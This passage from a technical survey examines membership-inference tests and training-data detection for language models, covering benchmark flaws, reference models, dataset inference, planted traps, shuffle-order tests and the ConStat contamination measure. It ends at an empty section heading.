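LiRA also estimates how much a text's likelihood varies from one training run to another. Suppose models trained without the phrase score −2.80 on average, models trained with it score −2.60, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The target's −2.54 is then about 25 times as probable among models trained with the phrase. If the standard deviation were 0.40, it would be only 1.2 times as probable, and the test would be close to useless.

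The full LiRA method needs many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. An offline version uses only models trained without it. Banaei and colleagues point out that if the tester has one such model and assumes the same variation for every text, offline LiRA ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does.

### Early success on flawed benchmarks

Evaluating a membership test requires texts known to be in or out of the training data. Shi and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would work for any model, including those with secret training data, so they built WikiMIA by splitting Wikipedia pages by date. Its members are 394 pages about events from before 2017, which models released later had very probably trained on. Its non-members are 394 pages about events from 2023 or later, which those models could not have trained on. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five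 models, compared with 0.67 for the loss score.

Other researchers quickly adopted this design. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new membership tests for language models in 2024, most of them evaluated on texts that researchers had sorted into members and non-members after the model's release. Reported AUCs rose to 0.8 and above.

Pages from 2016 and pages from 2023 differ in more than whether a model was trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to sort the WikiMIA pages without using a language model. They extracted the dates mentioned in each page and called it a member if all of them fell before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published test. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the pages, and it caught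 94.7% of the members in the rest.

They did the same for seven other benchmarks and beat the best published result each time. Five of the eight show the range:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
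| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The rule for the arXiv papers classified a paper as a member if everything it cited came from before 2022. Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members reduced the problem but did not remove it. In one benchmark that compared papers from February and March 2023, the term "GPT-4" was about 25 times as common in the March papers because OpenAI released the model that month.

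The comparisons show that a good result on these benchmarks is no evidence that a test detects training. They do not show that the published tests were only detecting dates, because the word classifiers learned from labelled examples from each benchmark, which most membership tests do not get, and some of the margins are tiny. The finding that GPT-3 had trained on many copyrighted books relied on the BookMIA collection, so it loses most of its support, although it may still be true.

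Min-K% did almost as well on WikiMIA when Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the pages, with an AUC of 0.74 on both versions for the largest LLaMA model. A paraphrase shares few runs of tokens with the original, so it should carry little of the trace that training leaves. But a paraphrase of a page about a 2023 event still describes that event, so Min-K% may have been detecting how recent the events were rather than whether the pages were in the training data.

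Meeus and colleagues recommend tests in which texts are assigned to the training data at random. Testers can use a random held-out share of an open corpus, insert random texts before training, or fine-tune a model on a random half of a small dataset. For models already trained, they suggest comparing only texts from just before and just after the cut-off date, assuming that little else changes in so short a time. The benchmark with the one-month gap suggests that this assumption also needs checking.

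### Results on matched texts

OLMo-Detect, by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, is the broadest benchmark so far with matched members and non-members. It covers nine kinds of data from all three stages of training. The researchers ran 15 tests that need no labelled examples. The zlib ratio, one of the oldest, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all 15.

Three further methods learn from labelled members and non-members. The best of them also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on kinds of text missing from its labelled examples. The tests worked somewhat better on larger models, but the gain levelled off, with an average AUC of 0.56 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.60 for 13 billion and 0.61 for 32 billion.

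Problems from curated mathematics datasets were far easier to detect than anything else. Among the tests that worked at all (overall AUC of 0.60 or more), the average AUC was 0.86 on three curated mathematics sets and 0.59 on the other data. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the zlib ratio reached an AUC of 0.99 for the largest model. The AUC was only 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics, so the subject matter does not explain the difference.

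The number of copies does not explain the effect either, since the web text in the benchmark had nine copies per document on average and one of the mathematics sets had 1.25. However, that count covers only occurrences of the member itself. Mathematics training sets often contain many reworded versions of the same problems, and these near-copies could explain part of the effect. Whatever its cause, the effect helps anyone checking for contamination, because benchmarks contain the same kind of curated problems.

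Shi, Xiang and colleagues also measured the effect of poor matching by replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones. Every test's results changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of data they tried, and the AUC moved by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On web mathematics, poor matching raised the AUC of the loss score by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. A flawed benchmark can therefore make a useful test look bad or a useless one look good.

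ReCaLL did worse than chance on GSM8K. The test places a known non-member in front of the candidate text and measures how this changes the model's predictions. It relies on the added text disturbing predictions on members more than on non-members. On GSM8K, the added problem instead served as an example of the format and improved predictions on members. The AUC was 0.10, so an auditor who trusted the test would have misclassified most members and most non-members.

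The OLMo 2 pairs from Banaei and colleagues provide a stricter comparison because the two documents in each pair were also similar in difficulty. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.517 for the zlib ratio, 0.519 for the loss score, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++, where 0.5 is guessing. Among scores that used only the target model, the best was the average of ℓₜ − μₜ over all tokens, at 0.566, and none caught more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

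These figures are lower than OLMo-Detect's mostly because the two collections contain different kinds of text. On the pretraining data in OLMo-Detect, which includes web pages, scientific papers and code, the zlib ratio averaged 0.59. The ranking of the scores also differs between the two studies. Min-K%++ beat Min-K% on the pairs but lost to it on OLMo-Detect, 0.56 to 0.66, so a test's ranking on one collection is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

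### Adding a reference model

Scores that use only the target model mostly measure how difficult a text is. A reference model can correct for this, and Banaei and colleagues measured how much it helps, using three references of increasing quality. The weakest is OLMo 2 as it stood before mid-training, which anyone can download. A better one is a second official mid-training run on the same data in a different order. The best is the counterfactual model, which no outsider would have.

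| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss score) | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Retrained with another data order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Counterfactual model | 0.767 | 3.8% |

The retrained model does almost as well as the counterfactual, so an exact copy of the training run is unnecessary. But the retrained model used the official data mixture. An outsider would have to reconstruct that mixture, which is impossible if the developer keeps it secret.

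Better statistics help a little. Adding Min-K%, computed as a difference between the two models, raised the AUC to 0.816 and the share of members detected to 5.0%. Dividing each document's reference ratio by an estimate of its random error detected 8.8% of members.

Separate thresholds for each kind of document help much more. With one threshold for all documents, the held-out arXiv papers determined its value, because their likelihood had risen the most through spillover from the inserted papers. Members from other sources then had to meet a threshold set by unrelated documents. With a threshold for each source, the plain ratio identified 52.0% of StackExchange posts, 8.5% and 12.7% of the two groups of Wikipedia pages, and 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

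Inserting posts and papers into the training data raised their likelihood by nearly the same amount, but the posts were easier to detect because their scores varied less. Using more of a text improves detection only up to a point. For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and using the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

These thresholds were set using matched non-members, and the 52% also required the counterfactual model. The average over all sources fell from 16.5% to 8.2% with the retrained reference, and to 2.8% with the model from before mid-training. Someone who suspects that a commercial model was trained on a forum post would be closer to 2.8%, if they could get the token probabilities.

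The experiment used only one reference model of each kind, so a full LiRA with many might do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each one on a random half of a collection of web documents, so every document was a member for some models and a non-member for others. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling the number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

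When models were trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at 1 billion, so it did not rise steadily with size. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data stayed fixed, which fits the dilution effect in Hubble.

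Results for individual texts were also unstable. For many members, the chance that LiRA would identify them was close to 50%, and its standard deviation across target models averaged about 14 percentage points. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order could therefore turn a positive result into a negative one. A better score will not remove this limit on individual accusations, because part of the result depends on chance events in training.

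### More copies

Detection becomes practical when the corpus contains a text several times. For arXiv papers in OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of the papers used in training at a 1% false-positive rate after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so each threshold depended on one or two held-out papers and the percentages are rough.

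The Hubble texts of Wei and colleagues show the same pattern, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.58 for texts that appear once in the training data and close to 1 for those that appear 64 times. The number of copies matters more than the choice of test. A widely pirated novel or a benchmark reposted on many websites is therefore much easier to detect than a blog post that appeared once, even if both were in the training data.

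### Detection without extraction

If memorisation were a single quantity, the texts that are easiest to detect should also be the easiest to extract. Hayes and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50.

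None of the members could be extracted in practice. Even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the text once, a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt. There was no correlation between how detectable a text was and how extractable it was. A text can be detectable without being extractable because a membership test depends on a change in likelihood, while extraction requires a high likelihood.

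The result comes from a small model that had trained on each text once, and such a model will have memorised few texts well enough to recite them. Hubble shows that both detection and recitation improve when the training data contains more copies of a text. But for texts that appeared once or twice, a positive membership test gives almost no information about whether the model could leak the text.

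### Signals inside the network

All of these scores use only the probabilities that the model outputs. A model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, might hold more evidence. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations at each layer to separate members from non-members.

On a newer version of WikiMIA, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.78 for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2. A classifier that did not use the model scored well below this, so the result did not come from the wording of the pages alone. But the benchmark still splits pages by date, and a model may represent events covered in its training data differently from events that are not, even if it never trained on the page being tested. On two sets of post-training data with proper held-out examples, the best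 probes reached AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61. On present evidence, tests that look inside the model also perform poorly on matched texts.

The same study found that likelihood tests miss data used in reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues mixed 64 problems from a mathematics benchmark into Qwen2's fine-tuning data, held out 64 others, and compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions raised the AUC of the loss score from 0.49 to 0.66, and a second pass raised it to 0.91. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for correct final answers and tidy formatting, the AUC was still 0.49.

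Yet that training had affected the member problems. Before it, the model solved 14.1% of attempts on members and 13.2% on non-members. Afterwards, it solved 17.0% and 8.8%. The reward does not depend on the wording of the reference solution, so training does not make that wording more likely for members than for non-members, and a test based on its likelihood does not distinguish the two groups. With only 64 problems in each group, the change in accuracy is uncertain (the 95% interval for the final gap is 0.8 to 15.9 points). If the effect is real, a developer could contaminate a model with benchmark questions during reinforcement learning and pass every likelihood test in this section.

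### What a positive result is worth

The true-positive and false-positive rates do not say how often a positive result is right. That also depends on prevalence, the share of members among the texts under test:

share of positive results that are right = (prevalence × true-positive rate) ÷ (prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

Suppose someone screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 (0.2%) were in the training data. With the counterfactual model as reference and a single threshold, the test flags 3.8% of the 200 members, or about eight. It also flags 1% of the 99,800 non-members, or 998. About eight of the 1,006 flagged documents (0.8%) were therefore in the training data.

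The same formula gives the following results for the other detection rates from OLMo 2, all at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Test against the counterfactual model | Members caught | Right at 0.2% prevalence | Right at 5% | Right at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ratio, one threshold | 3.8% | 0.8% | 17% | 79% |
| Ratio adjusted for random error, one threshold | 8.8% | 1.7% | 32% | 90% |
| Reference ratio, StackExchange posts only | 52.0% | 9.4% | 73% | 98% |

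The same arithmetic applies when an author tests one book instead of a pool, with the prior probability that the book was in the corpus in place of prevalence. If the book was on a pirate site that developers are known to have used, the prior might be 90%, and a positive result at the rates in the first row would raise it to 97%. Most of the case would then rest on the evidence about the pirate site. A negative result at the same rates would lower a prior of 50% to just over 49%, so it would not clear the developer.

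Setting a test's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate requires many texts that resemble the one being tested but were not used in training. If a model's training corpus is secret, the only texts certain to have been left out are those written after training, and they differ in date from the text being tested. Outsiders can therefore rarely know a test's false-positive rate on a commercial model.

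Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of wrong identifications at or below 5%, a standard safeguard when testing many candidates at once. With the plain reference ratio and a common threshold, they identified no members, even when half of the documents in the pool were members. With the ratio adjusted for random error, they identified about 54 of the 4,832 members in that pool, along with three non-members, but almost none when members made up 5% of the pool or less. When they used the adjusted ratio to screen each kind of document separately, they identified 1,265 members when half of the pool were members, 170 when members made up 20%, and five when they made up 5%.

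## Can it be shown that a whole collection was used in training?

Evidence that a collection was used in training can be strong even if the evidence for each document is weak. Training on one article usually has too small an effect to distinguish from chance, but averaging over many articles partly cancels out the chance variation while preserving the effect of training. A newspaper can therefore test whether a model was trained on its archive without identifying which articles were used.

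### How the evidence adds up

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the contrast between an inserted document and its held-out partner averaged 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over n pairs leaves the effect near 0.0221 but shrinks its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) to 0.0309 ÷ √n. With one pair, the effect is only 0.7 standard errors. With 13 pairs, the standard error is 0.0086 and the effect is 2.6 standard errors, which chance alone rarely produces.

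Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs a test needs to detect training 80% of the time, if it may raise a false alarm 5% of the time:

pairs needed ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ d)²

Here d is the average contrast divided by its standard deviation, and the two constants come from the normal distribution. With the counterfactual model as reference, d is 0.71 and the formula gives 12.3, so the test needs 13 pairs. As a check, 13 pairs were repeatedly drawn from the data, and the test detected the effect in 81% of the draws. The test needs 14 pairs with the retrained reference and 87 with the publicly available model from before mid-training.

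The researchers also compared the average score of several members with the average score of the same number of non-members, without pairing them. With the counterfactual model, the AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for ten and 0.990 for twenty. The retrained reference reached 0.987 for twenty. With the model from before mid-training, the AUC for ten documents was 0.771, about the same as the counterfactual model's for one.

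These figures apply only if every document in the collection was in the training data. If only half of them were, the average contrast would be half as large and the test would need roughly four times as many pairs. If only a tenth were, it would need about a hundred times as many. A positive result also does not identify which documents the model trained on.

### When the sum is wrong

Averaging removes random differences between documents, but not systematic ones. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with a set of StackExchange posts, neither of which they had inserted into the training data. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Spillover had raised the likelihood of the papers by 0.0355 nats per token more than that of the posts, which is a larger difference than inserting a document once makes. A bigger collection would only have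 made the wrong answer look more certain. A scientific publisher could therefore win a case against a developer who had excluded all of its papers but trained the model on papers from other publishers.

The best-known test for collections relies on having a fair comparison. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, proposed that an author submit two sets of texts: the published ones that the model may have trained on, and private ones from the same source that the developer could not have obtained, such as rejected drafts. The test then has three steps:

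1. Split both sets in half. For each text in the first halves, compute 52 membership scores, such as the loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K%.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set a text came from. This gives more weight to whichever scores work for the kind of text at hand, since no single score worked for all kinds.
3. Use the regression to give each text in the second halves one value, and run a t-test on whether the two sets differ on average.

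The t-test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had trained on neither set. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the results:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

They counted a combined value below 0.1 as proof of training. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18 and fail, while ten of 0.005 combine to 0.049 and pass.

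They tested the method on Pythia models, using all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts per set, it distinguished training texts from held-out ones in every part, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of them. When both sets came from the held-out texts, it raised no false alarm.

The Pile was an ideal test for the method because its held-out texts came from the same sources as its training texts. An author's drafts are less comparable to the published work, and the regression in step 2 will learn any difference between the two sets, whether or not training caused it. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tried the method on blogs that covered different topics, and this small mismatch produced many false accusations. A dishonest author could exploit this weakness by submitting drafts that are deliberately different from the published work.

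The same study proposed replacing the private set with text from a generator trained on the author's own collection. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that this fails for collections the size of a benchmark. A classifier could tell the real text from the generated text with an AUC above 0.78 without using any membership scores. The test gave the right verdict in 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly every collection that the models had trained on. For web pages, the difference between real and generated text almost disappeared when the generator was trained on nearly the whole source, but a claimant with one small collection cannot supply that much text.

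Dataset inference also needs the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which many commercial services do not provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids the need for them by fine-tuning the model on part of the collection and measuring how much its output changes on the rest. The output changed more when the model had already trained on the collection. The claimant still needs comparable texts that the model has not trained on, to know how large a change is normal.

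### Why the error rate cannot be estimated afterwards

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that finding better comparison texts will never fully solve this problem. To convince a judge, a claimant has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who had not used the data. This false-positive rate is defined for one fixed text or collection, across all the models the developer might have trained without it. The claimant has only one model, does not know the rest of its corpus and cannot afford to retrain it.

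Claimants therefore estimate the false-positive rate on other texts that the model certainly has not trained on, but this estimate can be far from the true rate for the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain text would still give it a low loss, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss. A test that treats low loss as a sign of training makes no errors on the other texts, so its estimated false-positive rate is zero, although the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

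Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing only texts from just before and just after the model's training cut-off, which reduces differences in date and subject. Zhang and colleagues reply that this helps very few claimants, because it covers only works published in that short period. A developer may also have collected a source such as arXiv long before the official cut-off, so the earlier texts may not have been used in training. Developers sometimes add data from after the cut-off too, so some of the later texts may have been used.

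Unpublished drafts avoid the problem with dates but raise another, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne as Harry Potter. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus, the model would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

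Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had earlier found that membership tests often flag data that closely resembles a training item but was not in the training set. They described how a developer could demonstrate such errors to a judge and so discredit the auditor, even when the accusation is true.

Better statistics do not remove the difficulty. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses texts known to be unseen to guarantee a limit on the share of wrongly identified texts. The guarantee holds only if those unseen texts are comparable with the non-members among the texts under test, which is the assumption that Zhang and colleagues dispute.

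Their argument applies to whole archives as well as single documents, which is why the results from the 13 OLMo 2 pairs do not carry over to court cases. The OLMo 2 researchers could rely on a coin flip, but a claimant who looks for comparison texts after the fact cannot. The argument shows only that such a test's error rate cannot be guaranteed. A positive result on carefully matched texts could still carry some weight alongside other evidence, such as records that the developer downloaded the archive.

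### Choosing at random before publication

A claimant can get a guaranteed error rate by making a random choice before the developer collects the data. Suppose a news site hides a random nine-digit number in an article. Later, it ranks all possible nine-digit numbers by the model's loss on them. If the hidden number has one of the lowest losses, the model was probably trained on it.

The published string counts as proof of training if the model's loss on it is among the k lowest for all N possible strings. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a false accusation is then at most k ÷ N, because the site chose the string at random and only k strings can be in the top k of a model that did not train on it. This holds however the developer trained the model, so nobody needs to know the corpus. For a nine-digit number, N is a billion, and requiring a place among the ten million lowest losses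 limits the risk to 1%. The site can estimate the rank from a random sample of alternatives instead of checking a billion numbers.

The proof requires that the choice of string does not affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string that only a web crawler reads meets this requirement, but the name of a famous hero does not.

### The order of a benchmark

Some benchmarks contain a random choice already. If their makers shuffled the questions before publishing them, every order was equally likely, so a model that has not trained on the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. It computes the log-likelihood of the whole benchmark in its published order and again after each of m random shuffles. Then

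p = (number of shuffles likelier than the published order + 1) ÷ (m + 1).

If the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03. If the model had not trained on the benchmark, the published order would rank in the top three of the 100 orders only 3% of the time. If no shuffle is more likely than the published order, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles. A p-value of one in a billion would require about a billion shuffles.

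The researchers therefore developed a version that needs less computation. It divides the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring questions, and for each block it subtracts the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Suppose that 1,000 questions make 50 blocks of 20, and that the published order's log-likelihood is 2 nats higher on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 5 ÷ √50 = 0.71, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.003. The 50 blocks together are strong evidence, although no single block would be.

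To find out how many copies of a benchmark the test needs to detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including ten benchmarks of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further runs, it began to work reliably at about four copies.

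They then tested four public models (LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL) on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on the easy part of the science quiz ARC, with a p-value of 0.001. They treat even this result with caution, because they ran about 30 tests and correcting for this leaves the result at the edge of significance.

The guarantee fails if the published order was not random. Oren and colleagues suspected this for at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, and left out every file for which the test flagged a model that could not have trained on it. Because of this filtering, the low p-values that remain for LLaMA 2 (0.014) and Mistral (0.011) are only suggestive. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions and say that they have done so.

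The test also detects only training on the benchmark file itself. If the corpus holds the questions on separate web pages, in another order or reworded, training on them should not make the published order more probable under the model, though the model may well be able to answer them. The test also does not detect training on a benchmark's sources, such as the Wikipedia articles used to create SQuAD.

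### Planted strings

Other texts have no natural order to test, so their owners must add randomness. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) appends the same random string to every document in a collection and compares the model's loss on this string with its losses on other, unpublished random strings. In models trained on 100 million tokens, detection improved as more documents were marked, up to about 200, and longer strings made it more reliable because their losses varied less. As the training corpus grew to 12 billion tokens, marking 256 documents became less effective for a model with 70 million parameters but stayed about as effective for one with 410 million.

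They also tried a mark that readers cannot see. It replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, so the model receives quite different tokens. A random number decides which letters change in each word. This mark worked about as well as a random string of length 20, but it became weaker when several owners used the method on their collections, because the model then trained on most of the possible spellings.

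To test a much larger model, they looked for random strings that had entered its training data by accident. Programmers' forums contain many hashes, which are random-looking codes of digits and letters that software computes from a file. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on 341 billion tokens that included such hashes. The test detected them reliably if they occurred more than about 90 times. One hash of 128 characters was detectable after only 12 occurrences, with a loss more than ten standard deviations below that of unused hashes. Two others occurred often but mostly within one document, and the test found only weak evidence of them. An owner should therefore spread a string over many pages instead of repeating it on one.

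Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of accident into a general method in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. They search a collection for hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses, generate new ones in the same format and test whether the model ranks the real ones higher. Suppose a collection contains 100 hashes and the auditor mixes each with nine new ones. A model that never trained on the collection would rank the real hash first about ten times. The probability that such a model would do so 25 or more times is about 0.0013%.

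This gives dataset inference the comparison set it lacked, and it works on existing models. On Pythia and OLMo models, the method identified the collections used in training without false alarms. However, most novels and newspapers contain no hashes. A hash may also appear in copies of the same code elsewhere, so a positive result shows that the hash was in the training data, but not necessarily that it came from the claimant's pages.

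### Traps and invented facts

Mapmakers used to add fake streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, applied this idea to CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted a different artificial passage into each of 7,500 public-domain books, then tried to distinguish these passages from similar ones they had held out. The table gives the AUC of the best test, which compares the model's loss with that of a reference model.

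| Times repeated in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Only the longest and most repeated traps worked at all well, but they did much better than tests on books without traps, which had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52. Traps made of unlikely text were easier to detect (AUC about 0.8) than traps made of predictable text (about 0.65). Ten copies were enough when Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their traps, but a corpus of trillions of tokens dilutes the trace far more.

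A publisher can combine the results from many traps, as with documents, although an AUC of 0.75 does not prove that a model trained on a particular book. If the scores follow a bell curve and each trap has an AUC of 0.639, about 25 books with one trap each would give an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false-alarm rate. The publisher must generate each trap at random and compare it with unused passages from the same generator, as Zhang and colleagues require for their proof.

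A website can repeat a trap passage a hundred times by hiding the copies in its code, which would be hard to do in a printed novel. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler collects such hidden text. Varying each copy protects traps from the routine removal of repeated text, but Shilov and colleagues admit that a developer who knows about traps could deliberately remove them.

Invented facts are harder to filter out because they can be written in ordinary prose that resembles the rest of the corpus. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes adding such facts to documents. The owner later asks the model questions about them, which works on a finished chatbot and does not require token probabilities. As in the Harry Potter example, however, other people may repeat a plausible fact, and the model can then learn it from their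 pages.

Owners can also mark the wording itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a watermark that uses a secret random number to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and makes software choose green words more often when it writes the text. A model trained on enough of this text will also overuse green words. The method can work when as little as 5% of the training text is marked, but a single publisher will rarely supply that much of a pretraining corpus. It also suits machine-written text better than a novelist's own sentences.

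### What each method requires

| Method | From the claimant | From the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched documents and a reference model | Comparable documents that the model did not train on | Token probabilities, and enough detail about training to build a close reference |
| Dataset inference | About 100 to 1,000 published texts and a private set from the same source | Token probabilities |
| Order test | A benchmark that its makers shuffled | Token probabilities |
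| Natural identifiers | Hashes or similar codes, preferably found nowhere else | Token probabilities |
| Planted strings and traps | A random choice before publication, and many copies | Token probabilities, and filters that leave the strings in place |
| Invented facts | False but plausible statements in the published documents | Answers to questions |

Most of these methods depend on token probabilities, which the developer controls. Maini and colleagues propose that a court or another neutral party obtain them and run the test, but they note that a developer might refuse unless the law requires cooperation. A court with the power to compel cooperation could also order a search of the corpus, which would settle most cases more directly. Developers who want to make later tests more reliable can insert random text into the training data themselves. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in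 *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that the makers of the Apertus model did this.

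## How much does training on benchmark questions raise the score?

The tests in the last section can show that a model was trained on a benchmark, but not how many points it gained. The survey's exposure score does not measure the gain either. If 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions match the training data, training on them may have raised the model's score by up to three points, or not at all if the model forgot them or could have answered them anyway.

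### Two definitions of contamination

Most researchers define contamination as the presence of test questions, or something close to them, in the training data. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead calls a model contaminated if its score is artificially high and the advantage disappears on similar questions, whatever the cause. One reason for this definition is that a web-sized corpus contains examples of almost every task, so some overlap is nearly certain and reveals little about a score. Another is that developers can inflate a score without training on any test questions, by building many versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the benchmark.

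Their statistical test, also called ConStat, needs a reference benchmark that measures the same ability with different questions. A model that scores 72% on the original and 60% on the reference is not necessarily contaminated, because the reference may simply be harder. The test therefore uses other models to work out how scores on the two compare:

1. Run about 20 reference models from established developers, along with a random guesser, on both benchmarks.
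2. Sort the scores on each benchmark and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. It converts a score on the reference benchmark into the equivalent score on the original.
3. Run the suspect model M on both benchmarks and subtract the expected score from the actual one:

δ(M) = score on the original − H(score on the reference)

In the paper's illustration, the reference benchmark is easier than the original, and H converts 60% on the reference into 37% on the original. The suspect scored 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions, to test whether chance could explain the gap, gives a p-value of 0.01%.

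The meaning of δ depends on the reference benchmark. If the benchmark rewords the original questions, a high δ means that the model does well only on the exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, which the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write, a high δ can also mean that the model handles rewording but not new problems. An existing benchmark for the same skill can also serve as the reference, but then differences in format affect δ. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model scored 59% on the word problems of GSM8K, 39 points more than its result on another mathematics test, MathQA, would predict. The researchers suspect that the format explains the gap, since GSM8K lets a model reason in writing while MathQA requires it to pick an option immediately.

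To check ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models in 70 ways and discarded nine failed runs. They trained on only half of each benchmark, so the gap between scores on the two halves gave the true inflation. ConStat's estimates tracked it closely (r² = 0.94). With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models, against 71% for the best rival test, which looks for traces of the questions themselves. The one model it missed had a true inflation of about five points, so it can miss small effects. Its estimates are also relative to the reference models. If they had all trained on the benchmark to the same degree as the model being tested, that model would appear uncontaminated.

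Scores can be inflated even when the training data and the benchmark don't overlap. In May 2024, the top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard had a δ of about seven points on GSM8K against newly written questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and many developers chose their settings by benchmark score. With that many models, luck alone can raise the top score. If 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors on a 1,000-question test, the best of them will score about 75%.

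The effect of exposure is the difference between a model's score and the score of an otherwise identical model trained without the questions. Neither overlap nor δ measures this difference. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) argues that detecting exposure and measuring its consequences are separate problems. A model could learn something general from test questions, and exposure would then raise its score while δ stayed near zero.

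### Comparing matched and unmatched questions

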